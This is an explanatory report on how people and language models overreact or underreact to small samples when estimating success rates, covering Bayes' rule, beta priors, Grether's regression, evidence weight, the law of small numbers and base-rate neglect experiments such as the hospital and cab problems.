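# Small-sample overreaction in estimates of human performance, by people and by language models

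## What small-sample overreaction is and how it is measured

Small-sample overreaction is the error of changing an estimate more than a few observations justify. A manager who sees a new employee fail three of five tasks and concludes that the hire was a mistake is probably overreacting. In the 1960s, psychologists began measuring how people revise their beliefs, mostly using bags of poker chips, and economists later took up the work. Researchers now give similar problems to language models.

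A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Most people encounter language models as chatbots. A model reasons in writing when it writes intermediate steps, such as a count of successes, and then uses both the question and those steps to produce its answer.

This report asks whether language models or people overshoot the correct answer more after seeing the same few results. It also asks whether they overshoot more when estimating human performance (how well people do at a task, as a score, a success rate or a time) than when estimating other quantities, such as the bias of a coin or the failure rate of a machine. No study published by late 2026 appears to make both comparisons at once, so the evidence has to come from studies of related questions. Those studies use the word "overreaction" in more than one sense, and the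 arithmetic helps to distinguish them.

### Bayes' rule and the estimate of a success rate

A judge's prior is what the judge believes about how good a worker is likely to be before knowing anything about that individual. The sample is the handful of the worker's results that the judge then sees. A sensible prior usually starts from a base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the relevant group.

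Bayes' rule is the recipe for combining prior and sample. With only two hypotheses in play it reads:

odds after the sample = odds before the sample × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sample is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a firm has two kinds of worker, strong ones who succeed at 80% of tasks and weak ones who succeed at 40%, and a quarter of the workers are weak. That base rate puts the odds that a newcomer is weak at 1 to 3. The newcomer then succeeds at 2 of 5 tasks. The probability of any particular sequence of two successes and three failures is 0.4² × 0.6³, about 0.035, for a weak worker and 0.8² × 0.2³, about 0.005, for a strong one, so the likelihood ratio is 6.75. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance that the newcomer is weak. Someone who ignored the base rate and treated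 both kinds as equally likely would say 87%.

Real workers do not come in two kinds, of course. If the true success rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, Bayes' rule has to weigh every possible rate, which sounds like much more work. For a convenient family of priors, the beta distributions, it all boils down to a weighted average:

estimate = (prior weight × prior mean + n × observed rate) / (prior weight + n)

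Here n is the number of new observations, and the prior weight is the number of observations that the earlier knowledge is equivalent to. John D. Cook's note *Posterior mean* (2026) gives this formula and shows that a formula of the same form applies to other kinds of data. Sample size is replaced by precision for measurements with a bell-shaped spread, and by time for counts of events over a period.

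Now take a firm whose workers succeed 70% of the time on average, and suppose that this knowledge is worth 20 observations. The university course notes *Beta-Binomial Model* describe such a prior in terms of "pseudo-observations": it is as if the judge had already watched the newcomer succeed 14 times and fail 6 times. The newcomer makes 5 real tries and succeeds in 2. That makes 16 successes in 25, or 64%. The formula gives the same thing:

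(20 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.40) / (20 + 5) = 16 / 25 = 0.64

So the observed rate lies 30 points below the firm's average, and five tries justify moving 6 of those 30 points. (Statisticians call this pull toward the group average shrinkage.)

The weight of 20 reflects how alike the workers are. A beta prior with a mean of 70% and a weight of 20 has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so most workers' true success rates lie between 60% and 80%. If the workers differed more, the average would be a less accurate estimate for any one of them, and the newcomer's own results should count for more.

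Choosing the prior weight is harder than the formula makes it look. Medical statisticians, who call it the prior effective sample size, face this problem when they reuse old patient data in a new trial. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 trials that borrowed data with some safeguard against borrowing too much. In one trial of an HIV treatment for children, 13 paediatricians supplied the discount on the earlier data in advance. Only a third of the trials with a fixed discount explained how the designers chose it. If professionals writing a protocol often leave this unexplained, we can hardly expect a participant in a psychology experiment to have a precise figure in mind.

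### Overreaction, underreaction and sample-size neglect

Suppose a judge knows everything above about the firm, sees the newcomer succeed in 2 of 5 tries, and estimates 45%. The judge has lowered the estimate by 25 points when only 6 were justified. By the same formula, 45% would be correct after 40 successes in 100 tries, since (14 + 40) / 120 = 0.45, so the judge has treated 5 observations as if they were 100.

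Overreaction means that, given a correct prior, an estimate moves further than the new observations justify. Underreaction means that it moves less than they justify. A judge who says 68% underreacts if that is a move of 2 points when the observations justified 6.

Sample-size neglect means giving a result about the same weight whether it rests on few or many observations. It coincides with overreaction in the textbook cases, where the sample is small, but the two differ as the sample grows. The table shows three judges with different habits, all of whom start from the correct prior of 70%, weighted as 20 observations. The newcomer succeeds 40% of the time in every row.

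| Results seen | Correct estimate | Judge who always goes halfway to the observed rate | Judge who counts every try as four | Judge who counts four tries as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 64% | 55% | 55% | 68% |
| 8 of 20 | 55% | 55% | 46% | 64% |
| 40 of 100 | 45% | 55% | 41% | 53% |

The judge who always goes halfway ignores sample size. This judge overreacts to five tries, gives the right estimate for twenty only by luck, and underreacts badly to a hundred. The judge who counts every try as four responds to sample size but still overreacts in every row. The two judges give the same answer in the top row, so an experiment that uses only one small sample cannot distinguish between them.

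People have shown something like the halfway pattern. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky gave participants twelve problems that varied both the size of a sample and the proportion in it. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reports that participants concluded too much from samples of 3 and 5 and too little from samples of 9, 17 and 33. Benjamin doubts the overreaction to the smaller samples, because it is not the usual pattern in experiments of this kind and a replication with fuller financial incentives found underreaction at every size once its analysis allowed for attitudes to risk. The underreaction to larger samples is much better supported. Benjamin found nine papers that varied sample size and held the rest of the problem fixed, and in all of them people fell further short of the correct answer as the sample grew.

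People also shift from overreaction to underreaction as a single piece of evidence gets stronger. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people one signal at a time, at 16 different strengths, about which of two equally likely states was true. People overreacted when the signal justified a belief of less than 60%, and they treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. They underreacted when the signal justified a belief of two thirds or more. The estimated switch from overreaction to underreaction was at 64%. In another treatment, which varied the number of signals, people also adjusted too little for how many they saw.

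A small sample can be strong evidence, so this does not amount to a prediction that people overreact to small samples. In the firm with two kinds of worker, five tries multiplied the odds by 6.75. Starting from even odds, that justifies an 87% belief, far above the crossover. If the two kinds had succeeded 62% and 58% of the time, the same five tries would have barely changed the odds. The strength of a few results depends on how different the possibilities are, so an experimenter who chooses the possibilities partly determines whether people overreact or underreact.

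People can also neglect sample size only partly. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which is about how people judge an AI system's accuracy from its results, includes a model that expresses the degree of neglect. It replaces the number of trials, t, with an effective number, t raised to a power γ. When γ is 1, the calculation is correct. When γ is one half, 100 trials count as 10 and 4 trials count as 2. When γ is zero, neglect is complete and any number of trials counts as one.

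But a power below 1 can't produce overreaction by itself, because it only shrinks samples (a single trial still counts as one). Modeling a judge who overreacts to five tries and underreacts to a hundred also requires a multiplier that inflates every sample. The halfway judge in the table has a power of zero and a multiplier of 20. The power and the multiplier are separate quantities, and there is no obvious reason why a power below 1 should occur with a multiplier above 1 in a person, let alone in both a person and a language model.

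### A wrong prior or a wrong weight

So far every judge has started from the correct prior. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that workers in the firm succeed only 46% of the time, gives this belief the correct weight of 20 observations, and applies Bayes' rule correctly. After seeing 2 successes in 5, the judge estimates (9.2 + 2) / 25, or about 45%.

This answer is the same as the overreacting judge's, but this judge moved only one point to reach it. The mistake was in what this judge believed about the firm before the newcomer arrived. An onlooker who assumed that both judges started at 70% would wrongly conclude that both had overreacted.

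A judge might also have the average right, at 70%, but treat it as worth 1 observation instead of 20. The answer is again 45%, since (0.7 + 2) / 6 = 0.45. This judge might know how alike the workers are but fail to use that knowledge, which is an error in weighting. Or the judge might believe that workers' true success rates vary around the average with a standard deviation of 32 points. If they did, a few tries would reveal a great deal, so the error is in the prior. We can't tell which error the judge made from the 45% estimate alone. This is a serious problem when judging people, because judges may hold very different views about how much people differ, but it hardly arises with coins, since everyone has a fair idea of how much coins vary.

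Differences in priors matter less as the sample grows. In an exercise in *Beta-Binomial Model*, 31 of 35 statistics students prefer to treat "data" as a singular noun. Two priors with means of 75% and 25%, each given the weight of only 4 observations, lead to estimates of 87% and 82% after those answers, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 5. If only five students had answered, four of them for the singular, the estimates would have been 78% and 56%, a gap of 22 points. An unnoticed difference in priors is therefore easiest to mistake for overreaction in small samples, where overreaction is supposed to happen.

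An experimenter can deal with this by stating the prior outright, including how much the workers vary, though a participant may not believe it or take it in. The experimenter can also ask for an estimate before showing any results. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does this by recording a model's belief in a scientific hypothesis before any evidence and then tracking how far the odds move. After 16 pieces of evidence, the model that moved furthest, a version of Qwen3 that does not reason in writing, had multiplied its odds on the truth by about 2.7. Claude Opus 5 moved least, multiplying its odds by about 1.4.

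Each model is measured from its own baseline, so a different opening belief does not distort the comparison the way it did for the two judges who said 45%. But the measure gives only the size of the change in belief. Identifying overreaction also requires knowing how much change the evidence justified, and for scientific findings there is rarely an agreed figure. Researchers have kept using urns and coins for sixty years largely because problems based on them do have an agreed figure.

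### Grether's regression

The standard tool for separating the faults comes from the economist Grether's *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (1980). Psychologists had claimed that people ignore base rates when they revise their beliefs. Grether found flaws in their evidence and designed an experiment to avoid them. Participants watched balls being drawn from urns, so they didn't have to guess the prior or the process behind the results. The psychologists' claim held for participants who were inexperienced or had no financial motive to be accurate.

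The analysis outlived the particular result. In the form that Benjamin uses, it adds two exponents to Bayes' rule:

odds after the sample = (likelihood ratio)^c × (odds before the sample)^d

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight-line equation, so a researcher with many answers to many problems can estimate c and d by ordinary regression. Both equal 1 when the judge reasons correctly. If c is above 1, the judge treats the sample as more informative than it is, which Benjamin calls overinference, and a c below 1 is underinference. If d is below 1, the judge gives the base rate too little weight, which is base-rate neglect.

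The firm with two kinds of worker shows why it helps to measure c and d separately. The correct answer was a 69% chance that the newcomer is weak. A judge with c = 2 and d = 1 says 94%. One with c = 1 and d = 0, who reads the sample perfectly but ignores the base rate, says 87%. Both overreacted, in the sense that their belief moved from 25% to well past 69%, but only the first gave the five tries too much weight. The first judge needs reminding how little five tries show, while the second needs reminding of the base rate.

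Benjamin points out that the sizes of c and d matter as well as the balance between them, which people often overlook. When both are 0.5, they are perfectly balanced, but the judge in this example says 60%, which is too low. Both exponents can be below 1 in the same person, so reports that people neglect base rates do not contradict reports that people give evidence too little weight.

A single answer cannot determine both c and d, so the experimenter has to vary the problems. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the prior has no effect and any error is attributed to c. If the sample is equally probable under both hypotheses, the answer depends only on d. The experimenter also has to vary sample size, because c summarises behaviour and need not be constant for a given judge. If someone neglects sample size, their c will fall as samples grow, and an average across sample sizes may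 hide overreaction to small samples.

The model has recently appeared in research on language models. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) considers it alongside several other rules a listener might use to revise a belief, including correct updating from a different prior. Keeping that rule as a rival explanation is good practice because, as the 46% judge illustrates, a regression that assumes the judge has the experimenter's prior may show a distorted use of evidence where there is none.

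### Evidence weight

Grether's regression suits questions with two possible answers and a known prior, so it doesn't quite fit estimates of how often a particular worker will succeed. Studies of forecasts of a changing series use another method, regressing forecast errors on revisions. A more direct measure for success rates is a belief's evidence weight, the number of new observations the existing belief is worth, judging by how far new data move it.

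*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure small-sample overreaction in language models. It distinguishes the content of a belief, meaning what it predicts now, from its weight. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a coin that lands heads half the time. If the next toss is heads, an observer who began with no view about the coin should raise their estimate to 60% in the first case but only to 51% in the second. The two beliefs have the same content, but the second has much more weight. Asking for the current estimate won't reveal this difference, so one has to add evidence and see how much the estimate changes.

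The procedure starts with beliefs that differ in content, say 25%, 50% and 75% heads. The experimenter then adds the same number m of new tosses, with a high share of heads in some cases and a low share in others, and fits a line to the estimates that result. The fit gives two slopes. One, a, is how strongly the final estimate still follows the old belief; the other, S, is how strongly it follows the new tosses. The evidence weight is

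w = m × a / S

For the newcomer with five tries, a correct judge gives the old belief a weight of 20/25 and the new results 5/25, so w = 5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 20, the correct value. The judge who said 45% has w = 1, assuming they started from the 70% prior. Evidence weight can't distinguish overweighting the evidence from underweighting the prior, because treating 5 observations as 100 against a prior of 20 gives the same ratio as treating a prior of 20 as 1 against 5 observations. But if a judge, human or machine, squeezes all their answers toward the middle of the scale, w doesn't change, because both slopes shrink by the same proportion. In Grether's regression, the same habit would lower c and look like caution about the evidence.

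Giving past observations a weight below their true number therefore means overreacting to new ones, and a weight above it means underreacting. Li and colleagues tested nine openly available models on coin tosses, giving each model 64 past tosses as either a full record or a summary of the counts. Both forms provide the same evidence, but when the models answered directly, they gave the record a weight of between 20 and 53 observations and the summary a weight of between 9 and 151. After 16 new tosses, a belief with a weight of 20 moves nearly half the way to the new rate, whereas one with the correct weight of 64 moves about a fifth of the way. Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones.

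Three of the models answered differently when they reasoned in writing first. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. Their answers then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either form. The models used the written total even when they had miscounted, so the written step gave them a number to calculate with, whether or not it was correct.

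## The law of small numbers and the neglect of sample size in people

Some of the earliest evidence that people trust small samples too much came from psychologists. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman handed out a questionnaire at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. Their paper *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971, reprinted in 1982) opens with this question from the questionnaire. An experiment on 20 subjects has confirmed your theory with a statistically significant result (z = 2.23), and you now run 10 more subjects. How likely is it that these 10, taken separately, will also give a significant result on a one-tailed test?

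The median answer was about 85%, but the correct figure is a little under half. The z-score measures how far a result lies from what chance would usually produce, and for a given effect it grows with the square root of the sample size. If the true effect is as large as it looked in the first experiment, 10 subjects will on average give a z of 2.23/√2, or 1.58. A one-tailed test at the usual 5% level requires 1.645, so a typical repeat falls just short and the chance of success is about 47%. The true chance is probably lower, because significant results tend to exaggerate the effect.

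The law of large numbers is the theorem that a large random sample will almost certainly resemble the population it came from. Tversky and Kahneman jokingly used the name "the law of small numbers" for people's mistaken expectation that small samples will too.

The economist Matthew Rabin describes another of their questions in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (2000, published in final form in 2002). The average IQ of a city's eighth graders is known to be 100. You draw a random sample of 50 children, and the first one tested has an IQ of 150. What do you expect the average of the whole sample to be? The answer is 101, because the other 49 children should still average 100. When Abraham and Schulz put the question to 22 people in 1984, 13 said 100 and only 3 said 101. For the average to come out at 100, the remaining children would have to average just under 99, as if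 chance had to make up for the clever child. (With coins, this belief is the gambler's fallacy.)

### Representativeness and the hospital problem

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the neglect of sample size to a mental shortcut they called representativeness. According to *Subjective Probability* (1972), people judge how probable a sample is by how closely it resembles its population and whether it looks like a product of the process that generated it. A sample with 60% boys resembles a population with 50% boys equally well whether it contains 15 babies or 45. Sample size isn't a feature of the population, so someone who judges by resemblance is likely to pay it little attention.

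They tested this with a problem about two hospitals. About 45 babies are born each day in the larger hospital and about 15 in the smaller one. Over a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies were boys. They asked undergraduates which hospital recorded more such days. Of those who answered, 22% chose the larger hospital, 22% chose the smaller and 56% said "about the same".

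The correct answer is the smaller hospital. With 15 births a day, "more than 60%" means at least 10 boys, which happens on about 15% of days, or roughly 55 days a year. With 45 births, it means at least 28 boys, which happens on about 7% of days, or roughly 25 days a year. Kahneman and Tversky also asked a reversed form of the question, for which the larger hospital was correct. According to *Preservice Mathematics Teachers' Understanding of Sampling*, 56% again said that the hospitals would be about the same.

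Participants were just as insensitive to sample size when the samples were much larger. On average, they gave more than a 1 in 10 chance that over 750 of 1,000 babies born on one day would be boys, although the true probability has more than fifty zeros after the decimal point.

In all these questions, people are told about a population and predict what samples from it will look like. Someone judging a new employee has to reason in the other direction, from the sample to the person. Anyone who believes that 15 births reflect the true rate as closely as 45 do should also believe that 5 tasks reveal a worker's ability as accurately as 15. But people don't always draw the conclusions their beliefs imply, so the hospital problem is only indirect evidence of overreaction.

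### Versions that people find easier

Small changes to the hospital problem greatly improve people's answers. In 1977, Evans and Dusoir asked which hospital was more likely to have over 60% boys among its births on a single day. People do much better on this version than on the original, which asks which hospital has more such days in a year. The two questions are mathematically similar, because a hospital with the higher chance on each day will almost certainly have more such days in a year.

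In *Intuitions About Sample Size*, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997) collected 35 comparable studies in which people chose among three answers: larger sample, smaller sample or no difference. In the 29 studies that asked about many repeated samples, such as a year of daily records, the median share of correct answers was 33%, which is what guessing would produce. In the six that asked about one sample of each size, the median was 76%, and the two sets of results barely overlapped.

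Their explanation is that people rightly sense that a bigger sample gives a more accurate estimate. This intuition is enough for a question about one day. A question about a year of days requires a less familiar idea of how the daily percentages are spread out, and how that spread narrows as the number of births per day grows.

Some people seem to replace the harder question with an easier one. In another problem from the collection, by Well, Pollatsek and Boyce, 25 young men registered each day at one post office and 100 at another. Participants had to say which office would record more days with an average height of six feet or more. Of 21 participants who got this wrong, 11 later remembered it as a question about the heights within a sample, and only 3 remembered it correctly. For the question those 11 remembered, "no difference" is a sensible answer, since the share of tall men doesn't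 depend on how many register. Misreading may not explain all the errors, though. When Sedlmeier first demonstrated the tasks on a screen, participants still solved only 39% of the problems about repeated samples, against 73% of the others, but each group had just 11 people.

The comparison is imperfect because the one-day version of the post office problem also asked about typical results instead of extreme ones. It asked which office's average was closer to the national average, and that change is known to help people answer correctly. The answer options also affect the results. Reagan found that removing the "same" option raised the share of correct answers by more than 30 percentage points, though guessing alone would account for about 17 of those points.

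Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also reviewed 35 studies that used other measures, such as how confident people were in an estimate. Participants largely neglected sample size in only four. They concluded that Jacob Bernoulli, who proved the first law of large numbers, was right to say that everyone knows by instinct that more observations are better.

This is a fair reply to the claim that people ignore sample size, but a much weaker one to the claim that they overreact. Someone can know that 45 births are a better guide than 15 without knowing how far to trust either. The judge in the earlier table who counted every try as four would always choose the right hospital and still overreact to every sample.

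### Rabin's urn

Rabin modeled the law of small numbers to show how it could lead to overreaction. In his example, an investor is judging fund managers, each of whom has a fixed chance of a good year, independent of other years. An investor who believes in the law of small numbers instead imagines that each manager has an urn containing a few balls, marked "good" or "bad" in proportion to the manager's true success rate. Each year uses up one ball, so after a good year fewer good balls are left and a bad year seems more likely.

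The believer starts with correct beliefs about how common each kind of manager is and applies Bayes' rule properly. Their only mistake is in the probabilities they feed into it.

Suppose the urn holds four balls. An average manager, who succeeds half the time, has two good balls. The chance of two good years in a row is then 2/4 × 1/3, or 1/6, when it should be 1/4. A good manager, who succeeds three times in four, has three good balls, so the chance is 3/4 × 2/3, or 1/2, when it should be 9/16. A bad manager has only one good ball and so can't have two good years in a row.

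| Manager's success rate | Two good years: correct | Two good years: four-ball urn | One good, one bad: correct | One good, one bad: four-ball urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | 9/16 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

The believer underestimates the chance of two good years for every kind of manager, but by a larger proportion for the less able ones, who start with fewer good balls. Two good years should favour "good" over "average" by 2.25 to 1 (9/16 against 1/4), but the believer puts the ratio at 3 to 1 (1/2 against 1/6). If the three kinds of manager are equally common, the believer is 75% sure that this one is good, but the correct figure is 64%. In Grether's regression, the exaggeration from 2.25 to 3 corresponds to a c of about 1.35.

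A mixed record produces no such error. One good year and one bad favour "average" over "good" by 4 to 3 on both the correct calculation and the believer's, because the urn inflates both probabilities by the same proportion. Over two years, then, the believer overreacts only to streaks. The mistake shrinks as the urn grows. With eight balls, the believer takes two good years as evidence of 2.5 to 1 for "good", and with a hundred, the believer's ratio is almost right.

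The investor may also overestimate how much managers differ. Suppose that every manager is in fact average. After two years, a quarter of them will have had two good years and a quarter two bad ones. The investor expects only a sixth of average managers to fall into each group, so the streaks seem too common to be luck. If the investor allows only for the three kinds of manager in the table, the only mixture that fits these results is half good managers, half bad and none average. Rabin calls this fictitious variation, and suggests that it may be why people pay for financial advice from experts with no expertise.

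The more people differ, the further a few results should move an estimate of one person's performance. Someone who has overreacted to many short records, and so concluded that people differ far more than they do, will overreact to the next short record even if they calculate perfectly from then on, because their prior is wrong.

Hiring and firing can make an investor's estimates of managers even less accurate. An investor who drops an average manager after a poor start never sees the later results that would correct the low estimate. Managers who start well are kept, so the investor eventually learns which of them are only average. Because only the overestimates are corrected, the investor comes to believe that managers are less able on average than they are.

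A long record can mislead the believer in Rabin's model. Rabin refills the urn after every two draws to keep the mathematics manageable, though he admits this is artificial. A four-ball believer thinks that a good manager can't have two bad years between refills. Over a long career a good manager eventually will, and the believer then wrongly decides that the manager is average. If the believer sees only the totals and not the order, a long enough record leads to the right answer.

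Rabin acknowledges that he knew of far less evidence for overreaction to small samples than for the belief that streaks must end. His main example is a 1987 experiment by Colin Camerer, in which students traded assets whose value depended on which of two urns was in use. One urn had two red balls for every black one, and the other had the reverse. When the three draws they saw exactly matched one urn's proportions, such as two reds and a black, traders overvalued the assets tied to that urn, and they still did so after fifty rounds. But Camerer found no significant overreaction when all three balls were the same colour, although Rabin's model predicts it there too.

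He also gives the example of Bimbo Coles, a basketball player who made 37.9% of his shots in the 1997–98 season. The following season Coles made 15 of 26 over four games, or 58%, and a newspaper called the turnaround "stunning". He then made 7 of his next 21. A player whose success rate was still 37.9% would have had about a 76% chance of a run as good as 15 in 26 at some point in a season of that length. But Coles had improved, and he made 45% of his shots over the rest of the season. The reporter was right about the improvement but, judging by the word "stunning", overestimated its size.

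Investors with more at stake behave similarly. *Do sophisticated investors believe in the law of small numbers?* (2009) examined 752 hedge funds between 1994 and 2000 and found evidence that investors hired and fired managers based on short winning and losing streaks, which may seriously harm their wealth. Overreaction is harder to establish here than with urns, because some fund managers may really be better than others and nobody knows by how much.

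### What people expect from coin tosses

*Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2018) tested the beliefs behind the urn model more directly, with 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh and then 308 students at Berkeley. Participants estimated how often various results had occurred in a million computer-simulated sets of ten fair coin tosses and a million sets of a thousand tosses. The students also made estimates for a million sets of a million tosses. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of winning money, but the incentive was weak, because correct answers to a question about the spread of results would have earned a student about one cent more.

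For sets of ten tosses, the students on average gave a 50% chance of heads on the first toss, 45% after one head, and 35% after nine heads in a row. But 44% of the students correctly answered 50% to every question of this kind, and most of the others leaned toward expecting the streak to end.

Rabin's urn would need roughly 12 balls to match these answers. If half the balls are heads, the chance of a second head after the first is 45%. Two good years would then favour a good manager over an average one by 2.4 to 1, only slightly more than the correct 2.25. The four-ball urn makes the logic easy to follow, but it greatly exaggerates the average error that Benjamin and colleagues measured, at least for coins. A minority of people who reason as if the urn were much smaller could still overreact a good deal.

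Some of the students' answers don't fit Rabin's model with any urn. The students also estimated the chance that a randomly chosen toss was heads, given that five others chosen at random from the same set were heads. Their average answer was about 40% even for sets of a million tosses, but in Rabin's model, tosses that far apart have no effect on each other.

The answers also contradicted one another. After nine heads, participants thought another head about half as likely as a tail. Since there are ten ways to get nine heads in ten tosses, this implies that nine heads should occur at least 20 times as often as ten heads, when the true ratio is 10. But when participants estimated how often each number of heads occurred, they put nine heads at only about twice as common as ten. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that no single mistaken theory of coin tossing could explain both sets of answers.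 A manager may therefore judge an employee differently depending on whether the results come one after another or as a total, much as the language models in the previous section gave different weights to a full record and a summary of it.

### Doubt about very large samples

In the same experiments, students also made the opposite error, underestimating how reliable a large sample is. The chance of getting between 451 and 549 heads in a thousand tosses of a fair coin is 99.8%, but the students' average estimate was 41%. They gave about 30% to 450 heads or fewer and about 30% to 550 or more, when the true chance of each is about one in a thousand.

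Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond had earlier modeled this error formally in *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* (2016). People who make it underestimate how closely a very large sample will match the population. The error resembles the law of small numbers in reverse, but the same person can easily make both. Rabin suggests, with some deliberate exaggeration, that people have a single idea of how much samples vary and apply it to samples of every size. They would then expect too little variation in a handful of observations and far too much in a thousand.

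The wording of the questions could also produce this pattern. People who have to divide 100% among several categories tend to spread it too evenly, which inflates the rare ones. When the food-court customers estimated the chance of exactly five heads in ten tosses, their average answer was 39% if the alternative was simply "anything else" but 20% if they had to fill in all eleven possible outcomes. (The truth is 25%.)

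To get around this, Benjamin and colleagues divided the results of a thousand tosses into five almost equally likely ranges, so that a tendency to spread percentages evenly would not distort the students' answers. The students still gave 26% and 27% to the two extreme ranges, when each should have had 21.5%. They also gave too much to the middle range, 21% instead of 18%, and too little to the ranges in between. About half of the students overestimated both extremes and about half overestimated the middle, but only 5% did both.

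When the possible results of ten tosses were similarly grouped into five ranges, people's average answers were close to the truth, except for some extra weight on exactly five heads. This counts against Rabin's single picture, at least for samples of ten, where people seem to judge the spread roughly correctly. It also suggests that when people see the order of results in a short record, the law of small numbers may distort their judgments mainly through that order.

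Doubt about large samples makes people slow to learn from a long record. Suppose an average worker succeeds at half of all tasks, and a newcomer succeeds at 550 out of 1,000. An average worker would do that well about once in a thousand times, so the newcomer is very probably better than average. A judge who shares the students' beliefs about coins thinks an average worker would do that well 30% of the time, and so sees little evidence that the newcomer is better.

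## Base-rate neglect, and when people react too little

Someone who interprets a sample perfectly can still be far off if they ignore the base rate. The best-known evidence that people do this is in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). Participants were told that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful engineers and lawyers and written a short description of each. One group heard that 30 of the men were engineers and 70 were lawyers, and another group heard the reverse. Both groups read the same five descriptions, which the researchers said they had drawn at random, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. One of the men was Jack, a careful, conservative 45-year-old who had no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

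The group with 30 engineers gave an average answer of 50%, and the group with 70 engineers gave 55%. Going from 30 engineers to 70 multiplies the odds that any one man is an engineer by about 5.4, from 3:7 to 7:3. A description that justifies 50% in the first group therefore justifies 84% in the second, so the gap should have been about 34 points instead of five. In Grether's regression, a five-point gap corresponds to a d of about 0.12, when the correct value is 1.

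Kahneman and Tversky wrote one of the descriptions to give no evidence of whether the man was an engineer or a lawyer. Dick is 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, 20 points from the base rate each group had been given. Yet when the researchers asked about a man without describing him, participants correctly said 30% or 70%, so they understood the base rate and were willing to use it.

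### The cab problem

Tversky and Kahneman discuss another problem, which has a single correct answer, in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (1982). A cab hits someone at night and drives away. In this city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. When the court tests the witness in similar light, they name the right colour 80% of the time. What is the chance that the cab was Blue?

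Before the witness speaks, the odds on Blue are 15 to 85. The witness is four times as likely to say "Blue" about a Blue cab as about a Green one (80% against 20%), so the odds become 60 to 85, or a 41% chance, and the cab is still more likely to be Green. People typically answer 80%, which is the accuracy of the witness.

People who say 80% give the witness the right weight (c = 1) but ignore the base rate (d = 0), and ignoring it causes the whole error of 39 points.

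The wording of the base rate affects people's answers. In another version, the two companies have equally many cabs, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of the accidents. The calculation is the same, but the median answer fell to 60%. People can now infer from the base rate that Green drivers are careless, and they seem to use a base rate more readily when it looks like a cause. A manager might give more weight to "most newcomers fail because the training is poor" than to "most newcomers fail".

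### Objections to the evidence on base rates

The psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996) that these results had been oversold. In most experiments, people give base rates some weight, just less than Bayes' rule requires. Koehler also doubted that the textbook answers are always right. The share of Blue cabs in the city may differ from their share on that street at that hour. A witness who knows that most cabs are Green may also have taken this into account before saying "Blue".

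This is a good objection to the cab problem, but a weaker one to the problem of the lawyers and engineers, where the base rate describes exactly the group the researchers said they drew the men from. Participants may not have believed the researchers, though. Jack's description reads as if someone wrote it to portray an engineer, and if someone did, the mix of professions in the group is irrelevant.

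Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank tested this in *Presentation and Content* (1988) by letting participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves. Participants then relied much more on the base rate. The researchers also asked people to predict the results of soccer matches from the half-time score and the team's past record, which served as the base rate. In this familiar task involving human performance, people used the record about as much as Bayes' rule requires, even though the researchers only described the matches to them.

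Experience with real cases can help too. In a 1982 experiment, Christensen-Szalanski and Beach showed people a series of patients. Those who saw both the test results and the diagnoses later used the base rate of the disease, but those who saw only how common the disease was did not. Someone who has seen many patients with a positive test can remember roughly how many of them were ill. This memory already reflects the base rate, so they don't have to factor it in separately.

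Gigerenzer and Hoffrage used the same idea to make written problems easier in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). They replaced percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single imaginary group. In the cab problem, the group could be 100 cabs, of which 15 are Blue and 85 are Green. The witness would call 12 of the Blue cabs and 17 of the Green cabs "Blue". Of those 29 cabs, 12 really are Blue, which is 41%. Participants reasoned correctly about 16% of the time with percentages and nearly half the time with counts.

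Later studies found a smaller benefit. McDowell and Jacobs pooled them in 2017 and found that 4% of answers were correct with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. In a paper in the collection *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019), Weber, Binder and Krauss looked at why the second figure is so low. They found that many participants converted the natural frequencies back into percentages, which made the problem hard again.

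A recent experiment shows how small base-rate neglect can be. Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people two, three or four decks of cards and told them that a computer would choose one at random. The base rate for the first deck was therefore 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. After people saw one card from the chosen deck, they gave the base rate between 94% and 98% of the weight it deserved, depending on the estimation method. The row of decks made the base rate easy to see, and the base rate changed between blocks of questions, which probably drew attention to it.

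So d can be anything from about 0.1 to nearly 1, and the manager's case probably lies in between. A manager has often seen earlier newcomers succeed and fail, but nobody has counted how many did each, and the current newcomer's results are much more vivid.

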